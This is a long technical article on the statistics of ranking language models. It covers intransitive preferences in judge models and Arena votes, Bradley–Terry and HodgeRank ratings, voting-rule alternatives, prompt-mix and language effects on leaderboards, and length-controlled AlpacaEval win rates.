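Every win rate in this table is accurate. The mistake would be to read any row as a ranking of all three models.

Soft intransitivity can also put the wrong model first, even when all pairs are sampled equally. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. These figures closely follow an example in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026). A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts B 20 points above A, even though A usually beats B. Someone choosing between A and B should take A, unless the aim is to win as many comparisons as possible against this particular set of models.

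### Xu and colleagues' test of two judge models

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of intransitivity in a benchmark. The researchers used two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, to judge 20 models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. They recorded the probability that the judge gave to each answer, rather than a plain verdict. They presented each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the four results.

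They first chose four trios of models and counted the prompts on which the judge's preferences were intransitive. They treated an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. In an appendix, they repeat the count without this band.

| Trio | GPT-4-Turbo | The same, without the tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo | The same, without the tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between the models | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
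| One clear leader, two close models | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two close models, one clearly weaker | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Three close models | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that intransitivity grows as models become more alike and that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, is far more intransitive than GPT-4-Turbo. The tie band explains most of the second finding. With the band, a prompt counts as intransitive if A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. Preferences of 52% for A over B, 52% for B over C and 54% for A over C produce this pattern, even though they fit the Bradley–Terry formula. GPT-3.5-Turbo often chose an answer because of its position, so its averages over both orders were close to 50% and fell inside the band. Without the band, its intransitivity rates are about as low as GPT-4-Turbo's.

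Answer order also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity. For the three close models, swapping the answers changed none of its three preferences on 217 of the 805 prompts. Its preferences were intransitive on only one of those prompts, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's reasoning is also inherently intransitive, but for this trio, the only evidence is that one prompt. Presenting both orders, instead of one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitive cases by 17% to 44%, depending on the trio.

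Better instructions helped little. A checklist of questions about each answer lowered the number of prompts with intransitive preferences among the three close models from 68 to 64. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing before its verdict made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but raised the count to 153. Part of that rise may come from ties, because if the judge is nearly certain of each verdict after reasoning, two opposite verdicts average almost exactly 50%.

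#### From single prompts to whole models

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the prompts, no cycles remained among the 1,140 possible trios of the 20 models. They then simulated a smaller evaluation by randomly drawing one of the four stored results for each comparison. This produced a cycle in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

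Soft intransitivity remained. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also a contestant, had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have scored 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 0.72, a difference of 33 rating points. This difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors if the comparisons were independent wins and losses, though the graded preferences probably make the true error smaller. It is also one example from many trios.

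The choice of reference model changed the rankings. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the reference in turn, and only four models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of models kept their rank between any two rankings.

These figures overstate the damage from intransitivity. They are based on exact rank, so when two neighbours swap places, both count as having moved. Several of the models were also very close. For example, Qwen1.5 72B and Claude 3 Sonnet had win rates of 26.5% and 25.6% on AlpacaEval's own leaderboard, a smaller gap than the sampling error with 805 prompts. Even a perfectly transitive judge would therefore have ranked some models differently depending on the reference, especially if the reference was so strong or weak that few prompts separated the other models. Xu and colleagues do not report how much reordering such a judge would produce.

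### Newer judge models

Some newer judge models also produce few cycles on average. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four judge models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, compare eight systems' summaries of 30 documents. For coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of trios of summaries formed a cycle. For other qualities, such as fluency, up to 67% of documents had at least one cycle.

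Gupta and Kumar take the second figure as a sign of widespread inconsistency that the averages hide, but it can be high even when cycles are rare. Eight summaries make 56 trios, so a judge with cycles in 0.8% of trios, scattered at random, would have at least one cycle in 36% of documents. Llama 3.1 70B, which had that rate, had at least one in 33%. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses a similar measure, the share of sets of k answers that contain a violation, which rises with k even if the judge gets no worse.

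Mistral Small 3.1's results are better evidence that some documents are harder to judge than others. Overall, 4.1% of its trios were cyclic. If those cycles had been spread at random, about 90% of documents would have had at least one, but only 50% did. On the document with the most cycles, 17 of the 56 trios were cyclic, more than the 14 expected if every comparison were decided by a coin flip.

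These rates are hard to compare with those of Xu and colleagues because both depend on how similar the answers are and how the researchers treat ties.

### Human voters on Arena

Xing looked for cycles in 57,477 human votes from Arena. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing was left with 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing then split each pair's log-odds into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic part that they cannot. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds.

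Some of this is noise, since even transitive models produce apparent cycles in a finite sample. Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted Bradley–Terry ratings. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% and reached the observed level in fewer than 1% of simulations (p = 0.008). With ties counted as half wins, the evidence of real cycles was weaker (p = 0.06).

The cyclic part of the preferences is real but very small. Ratings that ignore it lose about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise, while the outcome of an even match carries one bit. No individual cycle could be distinguished from what chance would produce among so many trios of assistants.

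*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. When voters compared two related models and chose one, the better model won more often than the ratings implied. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. These percentages correspond to rating gaps of 105 and 73 points.

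They estimated how much the rating gap has to grow to match the votes, taking unrelated models as the standard.

| Relation between the models | Ties dropped | Ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Other models from the same developer | 1.12 | 1.06 |

A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 70% to 76%. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the factors were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 with ties dropped.

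Bakshi and colleagues explain this with an old idea from choice theory. Two versions of one model write similar answers, so voters compare them on the few details that differ, and the better version usually has the better details. Unrelated models differ more in ways that are matters of taste, which makes votes between them noisier. Voters also declared ties more often between versions of one model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%).

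Votes between near-copies are more decisive than the ratings predict. This fits poorly with Xing's preferred explanation, that voters have limited attention, because overlooking subtle differences should make those votes less decisive. Another possible explanation is that users want different things and related models share the qualities users disagree about. The Arena data cannot distinguish this from an effect of similarity on each individual vote.

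The pattern that Bakshi and colleagues found cannot produce a cycle, because it widens rating gaps without reversing them. Correcting for it changed models' ratings by 2.2 points on average and by no more than 8. The pattern matters mainly to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one, because Arena's ratings make the two look more evenly matched than they are. About 260 direct votes between the versions would measure the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

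Failing to find a cycle does not show that there is none. Toyoda therefore reverses the usual test by assuming that a cycle exists and checking whether the votes rule it out. For each trio, the test calculates the smallest change to the win rates that would create a cycle. The preferences count as transitive only if even the smallest of these changes across the whole pool produces win rates that fit the votes badly.

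This standard is hard to meet when models are close. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 54%. An evaluator who observed exactly these win rates would need about 1,300 comparisons of each pair to rule out a cycle at the 5% level, but AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts. The test also requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, so it does not yet apply to Arena.

### What a round robin repairs

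Xu and colleagues recommend replacing the single reference model with a round robin and fitting Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. Every model is then compared with the same opponents, so none gains or loses a place because it does unusually well or badly against one reference.

They compared both designs with Arena's ranking of the same 20 models. The round robin raised Kendall's tau from 0.632 to 0.684, or from 0.821 to 0.863 when they corrected both designs for answer length. Of the 190 pairs of models, it put five fewer in the wrong order without the correction and four fewer with it. The improvement may not come from handling intransitivity, because the round robin also uses ten times as many comparisons (152,950 instead of 15,295 for 20 models and 805 prompts).

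To reduce the number of pairings, Xu and colleagues propose a design based on Swiss-system tournaments, in which players with similar scores meet each other. The evaluator first pairs a new model with a random opponent from the pool. The evaluator then fits the ratings, pairs the new model with the closest-rated opponent it has not yet faced, and repeats these two steps until it has faced about log₂(M) of the M models already ranked. Ranking a pool of 20 models takes 65 pairings instead of the 190 in a full round robin, and the rankings agreed with Arena almost as well.

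The saving comes from leaving out pairings, which is risky if there is a cycle. In this design, the third model to enter meets only one of the first two, and no later step fills in the missing pairing. If A and B entered first and C met only B, the 60% cycle would appear as a clear order with A 141 points above C.

A full round robin cannot turn a cycle into an order, even though it includes every pairing. It gives A, B and C equal ratings, and the tie breaks when the pool changes. If the developer of C enters a second, identical copy, B has two opponents it usually beats, and A has two it usually loses to. B's average win rate rises to 53% and A's falls to 47%, although no model has changed. Removing C would instead put A 70 points above B.

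### Publishing the matrix of win rates

The simplest remedy is to publish the win rate for every pair of models. A matrix of these rates shows cycles directly, requires no formula, and gives readers choosing between two particular models the figure they need.

A full matrix of pairwise win rates requires many votes and is hard to read. Collecting 260 votes for each of the 90,951 pairings on Arena's text leaderboard would take 23.6 million votes, more than twice as many as the leaderboard had in November 2026. With only 100 votes per pairing, the margin of error on each win rate would be about 10 percentage points, and many of the cycles in the matrix would be noise. A matrix of the ten leading models is much more practical because it has only 45 pairings, but it still doesn't give the single ranking most readers want.

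### Ratings with a cyclic part

An evaluator can also keep the ratings and publish what they leave out. The method, called HodgeRank, starts with a measured gap for each pair. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, while Xing uses the log-odds. The evaluator then uses least squares to find the ratings whose differences come closest to these gaps, usually giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. Subtracting those differences from the measured gaps leaves the cyclic part.

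Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A and C are even. The measured gaps are then 70, 70 and 0 points. The method rates A 23 points above B and B 23 above C, which leaves a cyclic part of 47 points for A over B, B over C and C over A. The rating gaps and the cyclic part add up to the measured gaps. Between A and C, for example, A's 47-point rating lead cancels C's 47-point cyclic advantage.

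The full cyclic part is as complicated as the matrix it comes from. Describing it takes one number for three models, 171 for 20 and 90,525 for 427. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) estimates a rating model that includes a cyclic part, with measures of uncertainty, and acknowledges that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of models compared.

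Describing each model with a few numbers instead of one has brought almost no benefit on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues found that these models reduced log loss by at most 0.0002 per vote, from about 1.05, and made predictions worse for pairs without earlier votes. A simpler use of the method is to publish only the size of the cyclic part, as a warning of how far to trust the ratings. Xing, for example, found 4.2%, compared with the 2.5% expected from noise.

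### Voting rules and lotteries

Voting theorists have long studied how to choose a winner when majorities form a cycle, and some of their rules still produce a ranking. The Schulze method compares two candidates by the strongest chain of wins between them, and another method picks the order that contradicts the fewest majorities. Gupta and Kumar tried both on their judges' verdicts. Compared with Bradley–Terry, the two methods agreed with human rankings on one more pair of systems out of 28 for one judge, one fewer for another, and the same number for two. When every win in a cycle is by the same margin, neither method gives a reason to prefer the order A, B, C to B, C, A or C, A, B.

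A maximal lottery, also called a von Neumann winner, assigns each model a probability instead of a rank. For each pair, the evaluator subtracts losses from wins, so a 60% win rate becomes a margin of +20 points. The evaluator then finds probabilities such that no model has a positive average margin against an opponent drawn with those probabilities. For the even cycle, each model gets one-third.

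The result is less intuitive when the cycle is uneven, for example when C beats A 80% of the time and the other two win rates stay at 60%.

| Model | Average win rate | Probability in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 20% |

C has the highest average because it often beats A. The lottery favours B because B beats C, and A, which usually beats B, rarely beats C. Adding a second copy of C would only split C's 20% between the two copies, so developers could not shift the result by entering duplicates.

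If one model beats every other, the lottery gives it a probability of 100%, however narrowly it wins. Suppose A and B both usually beat every other model. If A beats B 51% of the time, A gets 100%, but if that win rate falls to 49%, B gets 100% instead. A change of two percentage points is well within the sampling error of most benchmarks. The method also requires win rates for all pairs, and it doesn't rank the models with a probability of zero, which may be most of the pool.

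If the cycle comes from different kinds of prompt, it is also better to choose a model for each kind than to use a lottery. In the example with code, creative writing and advice, sending code to A, creative writing to B and advice to C gives users the best answer every time, while drawing a model at random does so one time in three.

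## The mix of prompts and users

A single ranking has to weigh different kinds of prompt against each other, and the weights can decide which model comes first. Suppose A beats B on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts. If a share c of the prompts is about coding and the rest about writing, A's win rate is

0.7c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.3c

This is above 50% only when c is more than one third.

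| Share of coding prompts | A's win rate | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | −49 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 55% | 35 |
| 80% | 64% | 100 |

The models are the same in every row. On Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, 33.4% of the votes were on prompts about software and IT. With that share of coding prompts, A would win 50.02% of comparisons, so a small change in what visitors asked about could reverse the order. The same arithmetic applies to any other division of the prompts, such as into ordinary and harmful requests.

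Ratings depend on the mix of prompts and users because they are calculated only from the totals. A Bradley–Terry fit turns 55 wins in 100 into a lead of 35 points, whichever prompts the wins came from. Elo and the formulas with a tie parameter use the same record, so they depend on the mix too. More votes make the 55% more precise, but only for that mix. An evaluator can fit separate ratings for coding and writing, but must again choose weights to combine them into one ranking.

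A worse error can occur when models are tested on different mixes of prompts. Suppose A beats a reference model on 50% of coding prompts and 80% of writing prompts, and B beats it on 45% and 75%. A is better at both. But if 80% of A's prompts are about coding and only 20% of B's are, with the rest about writing, A's overall win rate is 56% and B's is 69%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A fixed benchmark avoids it by giving every model the same prompts. On Arena, models enter at different dates and the kinds of prompt change over time, so two ratings may be based on different mixes.

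### Where the prompts come from

The designers of a fixed benchmark choose its mix. MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, so coding and roleplay each count for 12.5%. These proportions need not match how people use assistants. A win rate on MT-Bench estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers on similar questions, split equally among the eight categories. Because the categories are known, readers can recalculate the result with other weights.

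Arena's ratings estimate how often each model would win a vote when volunteers choose both the prompt and the winner. Each vote counts equally, so someone who votes 200 times has 200 times the influence of someone who votes once. People who visit a site for comparing models may also ask test questions they would never need answered at work.

A company can instead sample prompts from its own usage records. The win rate then estimates how often a new model would give the better answer to customers' current requests. But these records cover only the customers the company has kept and the tasks they trust the assistant with. If the assistant writes poor Arabic, Arabic speakers may leave, and the prompts that would reveal the weakness disappear from the sample. Outsiders usually cannot check the result because the conversations are private.

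The wording of the questions matters as well as their subject. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* uses five wordings of each MT-Bench question, the original and four paraphrases by GPT-5.2. For each wording, a judge model compares all 190 pairs of 20 models, and the researchers count the cycles in the verdicts. They keep the 25 wordings with the fewest cycles out of the 50 in each category, and fit ratings to samples of those 25.

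With GPT-5 as the judge, the filter reduced the average distance from a ranking based on Arena votes from 0.068 to 0.056, where 0 means the same order and 1 the reverse. With M-Prometheus, a smaller open judge model, the distance fell from 0.083 to 0.070. But the filter also changes the mix of questions, since it can keep all five wordings of one question and none of another. When the researchers kept at most two wordings of each question, the distance was 0.070 with GPT-5 and 0.076 with M-Prometheus. The gain with GPT-5 had disappeared, so it seems to have come from giving some questions more weight than others. Paraphrases can average out the effect of an odd phrase, but they do not add new subjects.

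### Ratings that change with the prompt

Instead of averaging over the mix, an evaluator can let each model's rating depend on the prompt. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, applied this idea to ten models in a public set of about 140,000 Arena comparisons, leaving out ties. Each prompt can carry any of ten tags, such as code, creativity or maths. The rating of model i is

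rating = bᵢ + x₁cᵢ₁ + x₂cᵢ₂ + … + x₁₀cᵢ₁₀

where each x is 1 if the prompt has that tag and 0 if it doesn't. The number bᵢ is the model's rating on a prompt without tags, and each c is the amount by which a tag raises or lowers it. The rest is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

The researchers also calculated the range of ranks each model could have, given the margins of error for the rating gaps between pairs of models. If two of the ten models are clearly ahead of a given model and five are clearly behind it, its rank must be between 3 and 5. The table shows some of their estimates for prompts with a single tag, with 95% intervals in brackets.

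| Model | Code | Creative writing | Problem solving | Specificity | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–6) | 9 (6–10) | 1 (1–1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 6 (1–10) | 2 (1–8) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 4 (1–7) | 3 (1–8) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 9 (6–10) | 8 (1–10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Most of the apparent changes in rank could be noise. On problem solving, eight of the ten models could rank first, including Nova Pro, whose estimated rank is eighth. Only two of the 100 intervals in the full results contain a single rank. Each interval also has a 5% risk of error, so a few of the 100 may be wrong.

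The evidence for specialization is stronger when several tags are combined. On complex coding prompts, which have six of the tags, Qwen-Max ranks second (interval 1–3) and Grok-4 ranks last, with only that rank in its interval. On creative prompts, Grok-4 ranks first, again with only that rank in its interval, and Qwen-Max ranks ninth (4–10), so a single ranking for both kinds of prompt would mislead some people.

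This result depends on the formula, which adds up the effects of the tags and has no term for particular combinations. Grok-4 is fifth on code alone but last on complex coding because the formula adds the effects of the other five tags. Prompts with only one tag may also be unusual. The researchers' example, a request for brand names that combine Lego with résumé building, has three tags. Counting how often Grok-4 beat Qwen-Max on prompts with all six coding-related tags would be a useful check.

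Avelar Menendez and colleagues also studied prompt length, using about 55,000 older votes and five models. On prompts of fewer than 14 tokens, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 was clearly first and Vicuna 7B, a small open model, was clearly last. Once prompts reached 240 tokens, the interval for Vicuna's rank included every position from first to last. Beyond 1,127 tokens, the intervals for all five models did.

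The researchers found no significant difference in slope between any two models, so their data do not show that Vicuna catches up on long prompts. The formula makes each rating a straight-line function of length, so any uncertainty about the slope has a larger effect on the rating as the number of tokens grows. The researchers present length as one of the characteristics that change the ranking substantially, but their data leave open whether it affects the ranking at all.

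### Do speakers of different languages prefer different models?

A model may also be better in one language than in another. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from Arena, covering 52 models and 116 languages. It concludes that the global ranking averages over groups whose preferences are consistent within each group but conflict between groups.

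Part of their argument is that the global ranking hardly separates the models. On Arena's website in May 2026, the first model was 50 points ahead of the fiftieth, which they convert into a win rate of 53%. On the chess scale, which they say they use, a 50-point gap gives 57%. They got 53% by using powers of e instead of 10. They also call the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable. The gap between first and fiftieth is small, but it is far larger than Arena's margins of error, which are mostly between 3 and 10 points.

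Moondra and colleagues also count the votes that cancel because one voter preferred P to Q and another preferred Q to P. They put the share at 72% of decisive votes in the main text and at nearly two-thirds in the abstract. This much cancellation could occur without groups that disagree, if all users had identical tastes but voted with some randomness. For example, if the better model in every pair won 64% of votes, the 36% that went the other way would cancel another 36%, for a total of 72%.

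More direct evidence comes from 388 further rankings, each fitted to votes with the same language, language family or task, or a combination of these. The five leading models moved by 5 to 14 places on average between the global ranking and those for language families. Grok-4 fell to last place in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic, Hausa and Somali. Rankings for language groups had much wider gaps between the best and worst models, and gave higher probabilities to the votes in the group, than the global ranking did. Rankings for tasks alone were little better than the global one.

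Small samples could produce much of this pattern. A group needed only 50 votes to be included, but connecting 52 models takes at least 51 pairings. Ratings fitted to so few votes closely fit chance results, and the researchers scored each ranking on the same votes used to fit it. Task rankings probably had less of this advantage because ten task tags divide the votes into larger groups than 116 languages do. Randomly formed groups also had smaller gaps than language groups, but that comparison is fair only if the random groups were equally small.

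The researchers give an example from creative writing in Italian. Voters preferred Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini, and they preferred o3 to a model from Amazon, but nobody had compared a model from the first pair with one from the second. The fit still ranked all four models, with Maverick first and GPT-4.1 mini last.

#### Portfolios of rankings

They propose a small portfolio of rankings as an alternative to the global ranking. A portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings gave the winner a high enough probability. Five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. The researchers conclude that most users belong to one of five preference clusters.

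Five random rankings could cover votes equally well. Suppose someone orders the models at random five times and spaces the ratings so widely that the higher model always meets the threshold. Each order agrees with a given vote half the time, so at least one of the five agrees with it 31 times in 32, or 97% of the time. High coverage is easy to reach because the method chooses the ranking after the vote is known. One published portfolio consists of rankings from Thai votes, Dutch votes on creativity, Japanese votes on maths, Arabic votes on code and Romanian votes on domain knowledge. An English vote about tax can count as covered because it happens to agree with the Thai ranking.

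A stronger test would choose the ranking from the prompt's language and task before looking at the vote, and would use votes left out of the fit. Rankings by language may well pass this test, since training data differ greatly between languages, but the coverage figures do not show whether they would.

Moondra and colleagues also selected portfolios of models. By their measure, the six best models in the global ranking served 21% of votes well, and six chosen to complement each other served 39%. These figures rest on the same 388 group rankings, but one reason for the difference is that three of the global top five were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding the second version raised the share of votes served well only from 10.6% to 11.3%.

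### Representing large groups near the top

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) look for one ranking whose top places serve every large group of users. They contrast this with *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which makes Bradley–Terry scores depend on the prompt, so each prompt gets its own ranking. A user with a particular request can then see a ranking that isn't averaged across prompts, but a site that wants a single public list must still decide how to combine the rankings.

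Win rates alone cannot show whether a ranking represents its users. In an example from the paper, 60% of users rank six models in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A second population has ten equal groups, each with a different order, but every pair of models splits 60 to 40 just as in the first, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is A to F for both populations. In the first population, 40% of users who try the top three models will be trying the three they like least. In the second, everyone's favourite is A, B or C, so a user who tries the top three will find it.

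Haghtalab and colleagues use a criterion from voting theory called local stability. A list of k models is locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer any one outside model to all k. The top three models in the first population are not locally stable, because 40% of users prefer F to all three, which is more than the limit of one third. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models are locally stable for every k.

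To test Bradley–Terry on this criterion, the researchers simulated users from Arena data. They fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking of 20 leading models to the votes in each of the 20 most common prompt categories. Each simulated user's ranking was a random variation on one of these 20 rankings, with more users for larger categories. When the variations were small, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the criterion for the top four and the top five. With moderate variations it failed only for the top five, and with large variations it did not fail for any.

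The category rankings explain the failures. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked sixth overall but first in the two largest categories, which accounted for 17% and 13% of the simulated users. About 30% of users therefore preferred it to all five models ranked above it. The top three passed because that share is less than a third, but the top four and top five failed because it is more than a quarter and a fifth.

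The overall leader was the released version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so those users would almost certainly still have had a suitable model. Local stability counts how many users prefer an excluded model, but not how strongly. One of the researchers' methods repaired the ranking by putting the two versions of Gemini first and second. By the reasoning about portfolios above, a reader looking for variety would gain little from the change.

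The simulation shows that the problem can arise with preferences like those on Arena, but it does not show that real voters are poorly represented. Each simulated user has one fixed ranking for everything, while a real user may want one model for code and another for letters. The researchers also treated each category ranking as exact, although the intervals in the study by Avelar Menendez and colleagues suggest that many differences between categories are uncertain. The researchers' methods cannot run on existing Arena votes because the methods have to choose several comparisons for each user. In one simulated run, 39,080 users made a median of 24 comparisons each.

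### The same models in three Arena tables

Arena publishes separate tables for some kinds of use. IT之家 (2026) reprinted three for the week of 5 to 11 October, covering general use, coding questions and web development, where voters compare websites that the models built.

| Model | General | Coding | Web development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1st, 1,525 | 1st, 1,562 | 9th, 1,678 |
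| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | outside the top ten | 9th, 1,542 | 2nd, 1,786 |
| Kimi K3 (Max) | 16th, 1,488 | 10th, 1,540 | 14th, 1,654 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 22nd, 1,483 | 29th, 1,524 | 11th, 1,672 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 26th, 1,480 | 11th, 1,539 | 19th, 1,629 |

The labels in brackets are settings for how much computation a model may use before it answers, and Arena ranks each setting separately.

The clearest reversal is between Argon and Astra. Astra led by 108 points in web development, with a margin of error of about 19, so it should win about 65% of those comparisons. In the general table, tenth place had 1,494 points, so Argon was presumably at least 31 points ahead of Astra. Someone who used the general table to choose between them for building websites would have picked Argon, the weaker model for that task.

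Many of the other changes in rank are less certain. Only 38 points separated first place from 29th in the coding table. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's rating had a margin of error of 18 points either way, so its rise from 26th to 11th could be partly luck.

The pattern continued after new models arrived. In the last full week of November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon was first in general use and fourth in web development, the same places as two weeks earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led web development but, at a slightly different setting, was eighth in general use. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at the same setting in both tables, was 27th in general use and 17th in web development.

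Ratings from different tables are not comparable, because each table has its own pool. Kimi K3 had 114 more points in web development than in coding, but a lower rank.

If all three tables use the chess scale, the gap between two ratings in the same table predicts how often one model will beat the other. The first and tenth models were 31 points apart in general use and 139 apart in web development, so the tenth should win 46% of general comparisons with the first but only 31% of those about websites. The choice between them therefore matters much more for web development than for general use.

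### Is a broad average the right standard?

Developers sell assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for almost any task, so it seems reasonable to judge them by an average over many tasks. Someone who pays for one assistant and uses it for everything cannot switch models with each prompt. A broad average also rests on more votes. In October, Argon's margin of error was 9 points in the general table, 15 in web development and 17 in coding.

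If one model beats another on every kind of prompt, it leads in direct comparisons under any mix of prompts. Avelar Menendez and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ranked in the top five for all ten tags, while Amazon Nova Pro never ranked higher than seventh. A broad average is a good enough guide to differences this consistent.

Close models with different strengths are harder to rank. Suppose half the users of an assistant send 80% coding prompts and the other half send 10%, and the rest are writing prompts. If everyone sends the same number of prompts, coding is 45% of all prompts, and model A from the first example beats B 53.5% of the time. A company that can offer only one model should choose A if it wants to give the better answer as often as possible. But A wins only 43% of comparisons on the second group's prompts, so half the users would be better off with B.

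The argument for a broad average therefore supports averaging over the prompts of the people who will use the model, not over Arena's mix in particular, which depends on who visits the site and what they choose to ask. An even split between categories, as in MT-Bench, is no more neutral, because dividing a category in two would double its weight relative to the others.

### Reweighting to a stated mix

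An evaluator who knows the mix of interest can reweight existing comparisons to match it. For a win rate, this means calculating the rate for each kind of prompt and averaging the results with the desired weights. For a Bradley–Terry rating, each vote gets a weight equal to

share of its category in the desired mix / share of its category in the votes

Suppose 60% of the votes are about coding and 40% about writing, but future users will send 25% coding prompts and 75% writing prompts. To match that mix, each coding vote gets a weight of 0.25/0.6, or about 0.42, and each writing vote gets 0.75/0.4, or about 1.88. A's win rate against B then falls from 58% to 47.5%, so B leads.

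Reweighting makes the result less precise, because a few votes have to represent many prompts. By a standard approximation, 1,000 votes reweighted in this way carry as much information as 662 votes from the desired mix. If a category made up 1% of the votes but 30% of the desired mix, the equivalent would fall to about 105 votes. Reweighting can't account for a category that has no votes.

Averaging the ratings from separate tables can give a misleading overall win rate. If A wins 99% of coding comparisons and 40% of writing comparisons, its leads are 798 and −70 points. Their average is 364 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 89%, but A would win 69.5% of comparisons on an equal mix of coding and writing prompts.

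The evaluator needs a category label for every vote and an estimate of how often future users will send each kind of prompt. The estimate can come from usage records for an existing product, or from a survey or small trial for a new one. To correct for differences between groups of users, the evaluator also needs to know who voted. As Moondra and colleagues point out, Arena's public data include each prompt's language but not the voter's identity. Others can therefore reweight the votes by language but cannot give each person equal influence.

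Arena's reweighting of votes does not correct for the mix of prompts. In the formula that Haghtalab and colleagues reproduce, a vote's weight depends only on which two models were compared.

The evaluator can also publish the win rate for each category and let readers apply their own weights. For A and B, readers can work out the result for any mix of coding and writing from the figures 70% and 40%. This works only if the prompts within a category resemble those the reader cares about. If a bank's programmers mostly maintain old COBOL systems and the coding votes mostly concern Python, giving those votes more weight will not help. The bank would have to collect comparisons on its own requests.

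## What voters and judges reward: length, style and refusals

Even with a fixed set of prompts, a vote records only which answer someone liked better overall. An answer may win because it is correct, because it is longer and looks more thorough, or because the other assistant refused to help. Win rates and ratings count all these wins alike. But length, formatting and refusals are visible in the text of the answers, so researchers can estimate how much each affected the results.

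### Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval

The judge model in AlpacaEval picks long answers so often that a developer can raise a model's score just by telling it to write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-4 Turbo, which had a baseline win rate of 50% because it was also the reference model. Asking it for as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

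Their correction estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. It uses a regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction:

log-odds of winning = θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ

The first term, θ, is the model's general strength relative to the reference model. In the second term, d is how much longer the model's answer is, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the size of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so a large difference in length has little more effect than a moderate one. In the third term, γ describes how hard the instruction is for the reference model, and ψ describes how much this matters for the model under test.

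The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a regression to all the models on the leaderboard to estimate γ for each of the 805 instructions.
2. Keep those values and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so that adding a new model does not change older scores.
3. Set the length term to zero, predict the chance of winning on each instruction, and average the 805 predictions.

Suppose φ is 0.8 and the model's answer to one instruction is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61. If the regression gives the model a 60% chance of winning, removing this term lowers that to 45%.

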